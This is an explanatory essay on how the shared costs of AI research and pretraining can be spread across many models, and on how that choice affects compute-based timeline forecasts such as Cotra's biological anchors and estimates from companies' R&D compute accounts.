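# Sharing the one-time costs of AI research and pretraining across many models, and what timeline forecasts should count

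## Shared costs, added costs and three ways to charge them

AI developers do much of their computation once and reuse the results many times. They run trials until they find a design that works, which every later model can follow. They also train one large general model and then adapt it to many different jobs. The later models need little new computation because most of the computation behind them has already been done.

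This complicates forecasting when AI will change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. One way to make such a forecast is to estimate how much computation the AI system would take, then find the year in which somebody could pay for it. The estimate depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts the whole search that led to the system, a share of it, or only the last round of training.

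"Compute" means either the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), or the money that buys those operations. The two don't always rise together, since a chip that sits idle between experiments costs money but performs no operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

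### One system and its descendants

An imaginary developer wants to build a general-purpose assistant. Its researchers first run experiments, training small models with different architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections), data mixtures and settings. Some runs fail, some produce synthetic data for later training, and some produce models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates all this from the final training run, which produces the released model. The compute used for the earlier work is experiment compute, and R&D compute is the total of experiment compute and the compute used for final training runs.

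Once the researchers have settled on a recipe, they start pretraining by feeding a network a huge amount of text, images or other data. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of general information but is not yet specialised for a particular task.

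Post-training is all the training the developer does after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates pretraining as highly compute-intensive and post-training as moderately so. It also notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, so post-training isn't necessarily a small cost.

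Once the assistant is finished, developers can build other models from it or from its base model. A medical company, for example, could fine-tune the base model on a large collection of radiological images. It would pay for the fine-tuning and for none of the pretraining (leaving aside any licence fee). The original developer could use distillation to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run. In distillation, the finished assistant, as "teacher", answers a set of prompts, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on those answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who needed only 1,000 such examples to fine-tune a highly capable model. It adds that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so developers cannot use it directly to push past the best existing models.

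The experiments and the base model served all three systems, so their compute is a shared cost. The assistant's post-training, the radiology fine-tuning and the student's training are added costs, since each went into only one model. Denain and Wu likewise count pretraining once where a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version. But when the student learns from the assistant's answers, the assistant's post-training has served two models, so some of its compute should count as shared.

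### Searching for a recipe and training with it

Machine-learning researchers call using a training recipe the inner loop and finding one the outer loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an inner loop in which a training algorithm goes through the examples of one task, measures the difference between the model's output and each example, and adjusts the parameters to shrink that difference. The outer loop tunes the training algorithm itself by changing its hyperparameters, the settings that the inner loop takes as given, such as the learning rate, which determines how large each adjustment is.

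To score one choice of settings, a researcher runs the inner loop on each task in a set and tests the resulting models. She then changes the settings and repeats the process. The aim is to find a training algorithm that works well across the set and on similar new tasks. In AI companies, much of the outer loop consists of people reading results and deciding what to try next, but the costs are counted the same way as for an automatic search.

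The outer loop is expensive because every score requires at least one run of the inner loop. The researchers also discard nearly all of the models they train this way. If they try 900 recipes at a cost of 1 each, they spend 900 to find one recipe. Running the trials at small scale makes each one cheaper, but the recipe that does best on small models may do worse than expected on a large one.

The other point is that *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the starting values of the parameters among the hyperparameters. A base model is therefore the product of one long inner loop and also supplies the starting values for the much shorter inner loop that makes each fine-tuned descendant.

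A recipe is knowledge that other developers can copy at little cost. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leading companies what works could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. Better recipes lead to algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI cites a study of computer-vision algorithms which found that a developer in 2018 could match a 2012 result with about one forty-fourth of the compute.

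The same split can be applied to biology. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute used by one human brain growing to adulthood and the compute used by the evolutionary search that led to such brains. Counting the evolutionary search instead of the single lifetime raises the total by about seventeen orders of magnitude.

### The first model, the average model and the next one

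Call the research cost R, the pretraining cost P and the added cost of each model f. Suppose that N models all use the same recipe and the same base. Together they cost R + P + N × f, and three different prices follow from that total:

- the first model needs R + P + f;
- the average model costs (R + P)/N + f;
- the next model, once the others exist, costs f.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Let R = 900, P = 90 and f = 10, in any unit of money or FLOP.

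| Models made | Total cost | Average per model | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,090 | 109 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,990 | 19.9 | 10 |

The average falls fast at first and then levels off. With 99 models, each one's portion of the shared cost is 10, the same as its added cost. The average stays above 10 no matter how many more models join.

Amortization means dividing a one-time cost among the things that benefit from it, but the word has other uses in this literature. In its breakdown of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, Epoch AI counts "amortized" compute for a model's final training run and the experiments that supported it. This assigns a cost to one model, whereas the formula above spreads it over many. Epoch AI also estimates that research staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. R, P and f cover only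 compute, so they understate a developer's total costs.

The cost of the next model also depends on whether the existing base has the abilities that model needs. If it does, fine-tuning is enough. Otherwise the developer must pretrain a new base, which costs P + f, or 100, with a known recipe. In the example, the next model therefore costs 1,000 if the developer has neither a recipe nor a suitable base, 100 if it has only the recipe, and 10 if it has both.

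Sharing can also be partial. If developers use one recipe to pretrain ten bases and make ten models from each, they spend 900 on research, 900 on pretraining and 1,000 on added costs, or 28 per model. If all hundred models share a single base, the cost is 19.9 per model.

The invented proportions are plausible. The final training run takes 100 of the first 1,000, and Denain and Wu report a similar share for OpenAI in 2024, roughly 10 percent of R&D compute spending.

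### What a timeline forecast has to price

Cotra made her estimates as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the forecasting question in her report can be put in these terms. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title) is software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her concrete test is whether the economy grows ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cold Takes' summary of her work for lay readers, focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology.

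A definition by impact doesn't specify what the software looks like, so Cotra used a narrower stand-in, the transformative model, which is a single trained model that would have that impact if people ran many copies of it. She then estimated the year in which a single development project could obtain the compute to train one. According to Epoch AI's description of her method, that year depends on three trends. Algorithmic progress lowers the number of operations required, cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation, and developers become willing to spend more. Some of her 2020 inputs are now out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. Correcting this would change the year she estimated without requiring a different question.

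Timeline forecasts concern the first model, so average costs can mislead. Sharing lowers the average, but somebody has to pay R + P in full before the first model exists. A developer with a budget of 150 could pay for seven models at the hundred-model average of 19.9, but could not have paid for the first one unless others had already done the research and let the recipe out.

That condition is hard to apply because "first" is ambiguous. The first transformative model may not be the first model made with its recipe, or even the first made from its base. Weaker models may have used the same research earlier and earned money that helped pay for it. A forecaster then has to decide how much of R was already spent, who spent it, and whether any of it should count toward the cost of the system whose date is being forecast.

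Cotra also told Filan that her proxy could give too late a date, because a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could. (It could also give too early a date, if data or training environments run short while compute is plentiful.) The cost of such a collection depends heavily on how much the models share. In the example, ten specialised models with one recipe and one base cost 1,090, which is 9 percent more than a single model, while ten that shared nothing would cost 10,000.

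### Three ways to charge the shared cost

A forecaster can charge the whole shared cost to the first transformative system. That system then costs R + P + f, or 1,000 in the example, and the forecast date is the year in which one project can pay the full amount. The number of models that later benefit doesn't matter.

The cost can also be charged to the field as a whole. Many organisations then pay for the research over many years and out of separate budgets, and only a portion is charged to the transformative system. The forecaster has to decide how many projects share the cost. If ten projects split R equally and each does its own pretraining, the system's bill is 90 + 90 + 10 = 190. If ninety projects split it, the bill is 110. P can be shared in the same way when one organisation pretrains a base and others adapt it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that different developers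 sometimes carry out different stages. Since the research still has to happen before the system can exist, the forecast must also cover how quickly the field does its research and who funds it. One way to do this is to model algorithmic progress, with research spending in one year lowering the training requirement in the next.

The remaining option leaves out the research cost and counts only the final training run, P + f, which is 100 in the example. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* does this. It estimates the dollar cost of compute for final training runs and extends the trend to find when the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. A forecaster who expects a suitable base model to exist already could also leave out P, which would reduce the cost to 10.

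A forecaster who charges the research to the field and one who leaves it out can arrive at nearly the same cost for the system itself. When ninety projects share the research, the figures are 110 and 100 respectively. The two forecasts still rest on different claims, because only the first forecaster has to show that the field can pay for the research and finish it in time.

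## Biological anchors: charging evolution's search to one system, or to none

Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s, people such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain and asked when the price of a computer that powerful would fall to perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. These forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they left out the cost of searching for the right program, which even a computer powerful enough to run a human brain would need.

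Evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn as well as ours, while a child grows up with one in a couple of decades. Cotra's report gives six estimates, called biological anchors, of the compute it would take to train a transformative model. The lifetime anchor leaves out evolution's search, the evolution anchor includes all of it in the compute for one system, and the genome anchor includes a search that takes much less compute. The other three start from the size of the brain and from trends in machine learning. All six are estimates for the methods of 2020, and they fall as methods improve. Cotra assumed an improvement of 30 percent a year, while Astral Codex Ten puts it at 200 percent.

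### One model, copied everywhere

Cotra estimated the cost of one transformative model that people would copy and use everywhere. She told Filan that it wouldn't have to match humans at everything. Her reference point was a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a system would be enough to be transformative, though perhaps more than necessary.

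Because a trained model can be copied, it is reasonable to estimate the cost of training just one. Each extra copy needs only the hardware to run it, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over a million copies, but must pay all of it before making any.

The proxy excludes sharing between different models, but Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues at Open Philanthropy often had in mind either one model or a cluster of models with roughly similar architectures. The models in a cluster could share the search for that architecture.

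Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, expects something closer to the cluster. He thinks narrow systems will first prove useful at a few tasks, then spread through the economy and become steadily broader, until some combination of them can automate enough of science to be transformative. On this view, forecasters have no single "master run" to charge evolution's search to.

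### The lifetime anchor: evolution's work comes free

A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each one fires about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate counts each firing as one to ten FLOP. She settles on 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain, relying on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. Neurons may also compute internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much.

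Cotra then counts about a billion seconds, or 32 years, from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds gives 10^24 FLOP. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, this would cost about $10 million.

This figure covers only the inner loop, one brain learning from one lifetime of experience, and none of the search that produced the brain. Cotra notes that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language. Evolution also shaped how the brain develops and how its connections change with experience, and a child inherits all of this. A developer can get the equivalent without doing the search only if someone else has already found an equally good recipe and made it available.

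Cotra doesn't assume that developers are so lucky, so she raises the estimate by three orders of magnitude, a choice she describes as somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons is that existing models need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also cites a brief comparison suggesting that human technologies tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

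Another of Cotra's reasons for the factor of 1,000 is that researchers might need some trial and error to build a baby's inborn knowledge into a model, or the model might need extra training to catch up. The lifetime anchor therefore includes a little of evolution's search. We can't tell how much, because the one factor covers all of her reasons together.

The adjusted median is 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then corrects for what companies had already done. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and several companies could have paid for much larger runs. She reasons that if a run of that size could produce a transformative model, somebody would probably have trained one, or at least come close enough to make a great deal of money. She therefore rules out everything below 10^23 FLOP and lowers the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30 percent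 of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median to 10^28.

PaLM has since provided more evidence of the same kind. It was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two human lifetimes' worth, and it didn't transform the economy. The unadjusted figure is therefore too low for the training methods that developers had in 2022. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, meaning a 5 percent chance that its estimate of the compute required is roughly right.

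### The evolution anchor: one system pays for everything

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons appeared by the total computation that nervous systems perform per second. Neurons probably first appeared around the time animals split from other eukaryotes, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.

The second number is much harder to estimate. Cotra starts with nematodes, small worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at once. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm 10^4 FLOP per second, or 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^21 worms. The seven billion humans alive when she was writing come to a similar total, 7 × 10^24, but there were no humans for nearly all of the 600 million years. She concludes that the average ancestor was tiny and did about as much computation as a nematode.

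Multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second gives 10^41 FLOP. At the price used above, that would cost 10^24 dollars, or a trillion trillion. AlphaStar's training run used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution.

Cotra believes that developers could do better than nature, because natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need and survival in the wild is a noisy test of intelligence. She allows for this by giving lower values more probability than higher ones. She still leaves the median at 10^41, partly because she had spent the least time on this anchor and partly because she may have undercounted. For ancestors with very few neurons, for instance, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nervous system.

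The formula also has no term for animals' bodies and surroundings, which a developer replaying evolution would have to simulate in some form. Cotra expects that in AI training, running the environment will usually take much less compute than running the model inside it. This is more plausible for a model the size of a human brain than for a worm with 7,500 synapses. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms of the evolution anchor in 2023, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

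Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent. She gives another 10 percent to the possibility that the requirement is higher still, and in her timeline she conservatively assumes that in this case nobody develops transformative AI this century. The anchor is therefore more useful as a ceiling than as a best guess. Karnofsky uses it this way when he argues that it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, because by then, on Cotra's projections, one project could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

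### The genome anchor: a cheaper search

Evolution searched over genomes rather than individual synapses, and a genome is small compared with the brain that grows from it. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. In the genome anchor, Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

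Her formula for the cost of a training run multiplies three numbers:

- the compute needed to run the model for one "subjective second", meaning an amount of thinking that would take a human a second;
- the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before the training algorithm can tell whether a change has made it better or worse;
- the number of data points, each lasting one horizon.

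Cotra uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for the compute, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. The horizon is between 1 and 32 subjective years, with an average of about 5 years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds. It is this long because she assumes training must select for an ability that evolution also selected for, such as learning new skills quickly. Natural selection may have needed a whole generation to distinguish between two animals that differed in how well they learned.

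The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, P. In another example in the report, Cotra uses the rule 1,700 × P^0.8. Here P is 7.5 × 10^8, which gives about 2 × 10^10 data points, and the three numbers multiply to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Her stated median is ten times lower, at 3 × 10^33, possibly because she combines whole probability distributions instead of single values. Assuming one data point per parameter, as she does when discussing mice, would give about 10^33.

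By any of these figures, the genome anchor requires at least six orders of magnitude less compute than the evolution anchor. The developer still needs compute for a search over many subjective lifetimes, but not for 600 million years of animal evolution.

Whether this is the full requirement depends on how one reads the anchor. On one reading, researchers design an architecture that can turn a genome-sized set of parameters into a brain-sized model, just as evolution had to find the biological machinery that grows a brain from a genome. The 3 × 10^33 FLOP would cover training with such an architecture, but not discovering it.

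On the other reading, which Cotra finds more convincing, the developer trains an ordinary large network, and genome size only indicates how much of the training must involve long tasks. This network needs no special architecture, so the estimate doesn't leave out the work of finding one. She gives the genome anchor a total weight of 10 percent.

### Where Cotra puts her weight

The three remaining anchors, which she calls neural network anchors, get 65 percent between them. She assumes that the model in these anchors runs on the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, as an ordinary neural network of that size might. The three differ in the horizon, which has a median of 32 seconds in the short version, about 9 hours in the medium and about a year in the long.

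The horizon largely determines how much of evolution's work the developer has to repeat. With a long horizon, the training run has to find a model that learns as efficiently as a person, so it includes a search like evolution's, but with a better search method. With a short horizon, most of that computation is unnecessary. Some of the people Cotra spoke to think that a model trained only to predict what comes next would learn concepts that carry over to many other skills, and would then need very little fine-tuning for each one.

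| Anchor | What the developer pays for | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One lifetime of learning, plus an allowance for worse methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A search over a genome-sized set of parameters | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
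| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The whole of evolution's search | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gives little weight to either extreme, with 5 percent on the anchor that leaves out evolution's search and 10 percent on the one that counts all of it. The four anchors in between get 75 percent, but they still cover a wide range. The long-horizon median is ten million times the short-horizon median, and Cotra told Filan that her overall estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

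### Splitting evolution's bill

If evolution's search only had to happen once, it may seem unfair to count all of its compute toward one system. The search produced many humans with the same basic design, so its compute could be divided among them. If about 10^11 people have ever lived, each person's share of the 10^41 FLOP is about 10^30 FLOP.

That is still a million times the 10^24 FLOP of a lifetime's learning. Each person's share of the search would shrink to that size only after 10^17 people had lived, a million times the assumed total of a hundred billion. By contrast, in the earlier example with invented numbers, a hundred models were enough to bring the shared cost per model down to about the level of the added cost.

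The compute attributed to a human therefore depends on whether we count the first, the average or the next one. The first needed the whole search, at 10^41 FLOP. The average is 10^30, and one more child takes 10^24. In a forecast, the first transformative model corresponds to the first human, so the number of people who came later doesn't reduce the compute required. Replacing the single model with a cluster of specialised models wouldn't help much, for the same reason. If ten models shared evolution's search, each one's share would be 10^40 FLOP, but someone would still have to run the full 10^41 before any of them could work. Specialised models could arrive sooner if each needed a smaller search to begin with.

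Another problem with attributing evolution's computation to humans is that the same search also produced worms, crows, dogs and every other animal with a nervous system. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the total computation that all those animals performed during their lives. AI researchers discard most of their trial models, but the animals in evolution's search were also its finished products.

If the search's compute is divided equally among all the animals, each share equals what the average animal computed in its lifetime, so there is no separate search term to count. If the average animal did 10^4 FLOP per second and lived for a million seconds, or about twelve days, each share would be 10^10 FLOP. A forecast could therefore count 10^41 FLOP for the whole search or 10^10 FLOP for one animal's share.

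For forecasting, it is more useful to ask how much of the search was still to come when the project began. The human line separated from that of the chimpanzees roughly six million years ago. That is 1 percent of the period Cotra counts, so counting only the search since then reduces the total to 10^39 FLOP. Counting only members of the human line reduces it much further. A million individuals at a time, each with a brain as powerful as a modern one, would have done about 2 × 10^35 FLOP over those six million years. The population figure is invented, but the example shows how much less computation a search needs when it starts from a good existing design, in this case an ape.

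An AI developer similarly starts with the published methods and existing models of its time. In Cotra's evolution anchor, the developer starts from almost nothing, a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. This is partly why the anchor is a cautious upper estimate, and also why it's a poor measure of what a developer with good existing methods would still have to spend.

### The researchers' own experiments

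Besides evolution's search, Cotra's framework includes the work of human researchers, who have to figure out how to set up the training and need compute for their trials. Cotra gives them about two to five years. For the genome anchor, for example, she considers whether researchers could design a genome-like architecture with "~2-5 years of trying". She allows the same period in the lifetime anchor for finding a way to train a large model on far less data than current trends suggest.

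Her training formula covers a single run and has no term for the trial runs that researchers would make during those years. None of the four main components of her model, which she lists in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, is a separate allowance for experiments. The lifetime anchor comes closest, because its factor of 1,000 includes an unspecified amount for trial and error.

Cotra's framework therefore combines all three ways of accounting for compute. It counts any search inside the transformative model's own training run toward that model, which in the evolution anchor means all of evolution's search. It attributes general improvements in method to the field, so they lower the compute requirement from year to year without adding to the project's total. The formula leaves out the compute for the project's own experiments.

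By Denain and Wu's figure, final runs took roughly 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so everything else cost about nine times as much. If that ratio held for a transformative model, including the experiments would raise every anchor by one order of magnitude, moving the lifetime median from 10^28 to 10^29 and the evolution median from 10^41 to 10^42. This is small next to a range of 22 orders of magnitude, though a tenfold increase in cost could still matter to a developer.

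The ratio may not hold at this scale. Nobody would spend nine times evolution's compute on experiments to prepare for a final run that used as much compute as evolution did. If researchers can learn what they need from small trials, the experiments could use much less compute than the final run. They could also use much more, particularly if small trials mislead researchers and they have to repeat very large runs.

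### Can anyone who affords the run afford the rest?

Karnofsky raised the problem of uncounted research in his summary of Cotra's report, warning that her forecast could be too early because she assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. He later repeated the point, noting that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task. He wrote that this last step might be prohibitively difficult.

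One reader of the summary replied that he had greatly overstated the problem. The reader argued that calling compute the bottleneck doesn't mean a developer needs nothing else. By about 2025 developers would be willing to spend more than a billion dollars on compute for a single run, and such a company could very plausibly pay for data and salaries as well. The reader added that AI could transform the economy through many different tasks, and that something else would have to be holding back every one of them for compute not to be the bottleneck.

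Karnofsky agreed in part, though he still thought AI would need to become much more capable and more general than it was at the time. His summary had stated that paying for the compute would be enough to develop transformative AI, and he revised it to say that transformative AI "would (likely) follow". Epoch AI is similarly careful in its own summary of the framework, calling compute "a key bottleneck".

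The reader's argument works well for costs that don't grow with the training run, because they become safer to ignore as runs get more expensive. If a research team's salaries total $200 million a year, they equal a fifth of the cost of a $1 billion run but only a fiftieth of the cost of a $10 billion run.

Experiments are different because they use the same chips as the final run, and developers may do more of them as their budgets grow. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a company with $10 billion to spend on R&D compute would have about $1 billion for final runs. A forecaster who assumed all $10 billion could go into one run would overestimate the size of that run by a factor of ten. Cotra's date is the first year a project can afford the training, so the project may have nothing left for anything else that year.

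Whether a forecaster should subtract the cost of experiments depends on which spending trend she extends. If she projects a developer's total compute budget, she has to subtract that cost to find how large a run the developer can afford. If she projects spending on the largest single runs, the trend already reflects what developers had left after paying for their experiments. In that case the reader is right that somebody will probably pay for the rest, as long as experiments don't start to take a larger share of the budget.

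Karnofsky's concern about giving the model enough tries is harder to resolve with money. If a task takes months and the result is difficult to judge, a developer may be unable to buy good training data at any price, and researchers may need years to find a way around this. They could do that work while waiting for compute to become cheaper, so it might not add any delay. But Karnofsky thinks even 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and training environments. The reader's point about the number of possible tasks is reassuring only if those tasks have different obstacles. If they all involve long projects with slow feedback, the same problem could hold up every one.

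In Karnofsky's account of how AI might develop, narrow systems would come first, and their success would bring in investment and data for building broader ones. This suggests that the earlier systems' customers and investors would have paid for much of the experimentation before anyone trained a transformative system.

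## Company accounts: how much compute goes to research before the final run

Some figures for what AI companies spend on experiments and training runs are now public. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on R&D compute with what the final training runs of their released models probably cost. The developers were OpenAI and two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets, MiniMax and Z.ai.

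| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | about 10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | about 4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | about 8 |

The multiplier is total spending on R&D compute divided by the cost of the final runs. Multiplying the cost of a company's final runs by this number gives an estimate of its total spending on R&D compute.

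Each multiplier describes all of a company's models over a year, so it depends partly on how many models the company releases. In the earlier example with R = 900, P = 90 and f = 10, a developer that makes one model has a multiplier of 10. A developer that makes a hundred models from the same base spends 1,990, of which 1,090 goes to final runs, so its multiplier is only 1.8. A low multiplier can therefore mean a company does little research, or makes many models from the research it does.

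### How Denain and Wu worked out the shares

MiniMax and Z.ai went public on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their IPO filings. These accounts stopped before the end of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available. Because companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared this spending with models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025.

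To price the final runs, Denain and Wu started from estimates of the FLOP in each one, mostly from Epoch AI's database of models, and converted them to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 25 percent utilisation it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

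Denain and Wu didn't know the true utilisation or price, so they assumed that utilisation in pretraining was probably between 15 and 35 percent and the price between $1.50 and $3. The same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million under these assumptions. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to see how much this uncertainty affected the shares. In each of 50,000 repetitions, they picked one utilisation and one price and applied them to all of the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors for different models therefore don't cancel out, which makes the ranges wider than if they had picked values separately for each model.

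Reinforcement learning needs its own utilisation estimate because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. The study's main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of the same number of FLOP, so the choice of range could noticeably change the final runs' share for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

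### Where the OpenAI figure comes from

OpenAI had published no such accounts, so Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information and *The New York Times* about documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The documents put compute spending for 2024 at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years".

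OpenAI was therefore spreading the cost of research over time, and Epoch AI had to undo this to find what the company had spent. It assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the research bill $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8 percent. If the $1 billion was the full bill, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12 percent. The multiplier would be between 8 and 13 in all three cases.

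The cost of the final runs is less certain because most of it comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the $480 million for the final runs of all of OpenAI's models.

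Chip counts provide a rough check on the dollar figures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. Steady growth between those figures gives about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. If R&D had the same share of chip-hours as of compute spending, about 74 percent, it had 1.4 billion. By the middle estimates, GPT-4.5's final run would have used about 185 million of those R&D chip-hours. That is 13 percent, compared with 8 percent by the dollar figures, so the final run was a small part of the total by either measure.

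Some of the figures in the investor documents were projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI still thinks the totals are about right, since OpenAI earned around $3.7 billion that year and reportedly lost a lot of money. TechSpot later put OpenAI's total R&D expense for 2024, including costs other than compute, at $7.81 billion, which is consistent with $5 billion of compute. The final runs took 6 percent of that wider total, for a multiplier of 16.

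### Weak points in the multipliers

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. The company disclosed too little to estimate the cost of the model's final run precisely, so Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. The top of that range is more than the $32 million in the table for all of MiniMax's final runs. They consider the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

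Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, and the multiplier rises from 4 to 8. This understates the share, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the R&D total. If that research took a third of the R&D compute, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the share for everything else would be about 18 percent and the multiplier between 5 and 6.

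Z.ai's multiplier may be too low for a different reason. The company owns and leases some equipment, but the R&D compute in its accounts covers only what it paid to outside providers. Denain and Wu believe these providers supplied most of its research compute. Including any research compute from other sources would push the multiplier above 8.

These shares are also in dollars, and a dollar buys less computation in experiments, where chips often sit idle, than in a final run, where engineers work to keep them busy. Suppose that experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs (an invented figure). The $9 that OpenAI spent on other R&D compute for every $1 on final runs would then have bought 4.5 times as many FLOP as that $1, and the multiplier would be 5.5 in FLOP, compared with 10 in dollars.

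A forecaster estimating what a project can afford needs the dollar multiplier. Cotra's biological anchors are measured in FLOP, so multiplying them by ten to include experiments would probably add too much, at least given OpenAI's 2024 proportions.

The biggest difficulty, in my view of the arithmetic, would be timing if budgets keep growing quickly.

An annual budget pays for future models as well as current ones. Suppose a company's budget triples every year, and it spends as much on experiments for each model as on the final run, but does the experiments a year earlier. In a year when it spends 1 on a final run, it also spends 3 on experiments for the next model. Its accounts for that year give a multiplier of 4, although the true multiplier for each model is 2.

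Budgets have grown about this fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts yearly growth at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Denain and Wu's one-quarter shift only partly corrects the problem, because some research takes much longer than a quarter to reach a product. The multipliers could therefore overstate the research behind each model.

They also leave out research from before the accounting period, which pulls in the other direction. With spending that triples every year, though, the past adds up to surprisingly little. Last year's bill was a third of this year's, the one before was a ninth, and all earlier years together come to half of this year's. Charging a company's entire research history to one system would therefore cost at most 1.5 times as much as charging the latest year's research. (This covers only one company's spending, and the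 company may have learned a great deal from others.)

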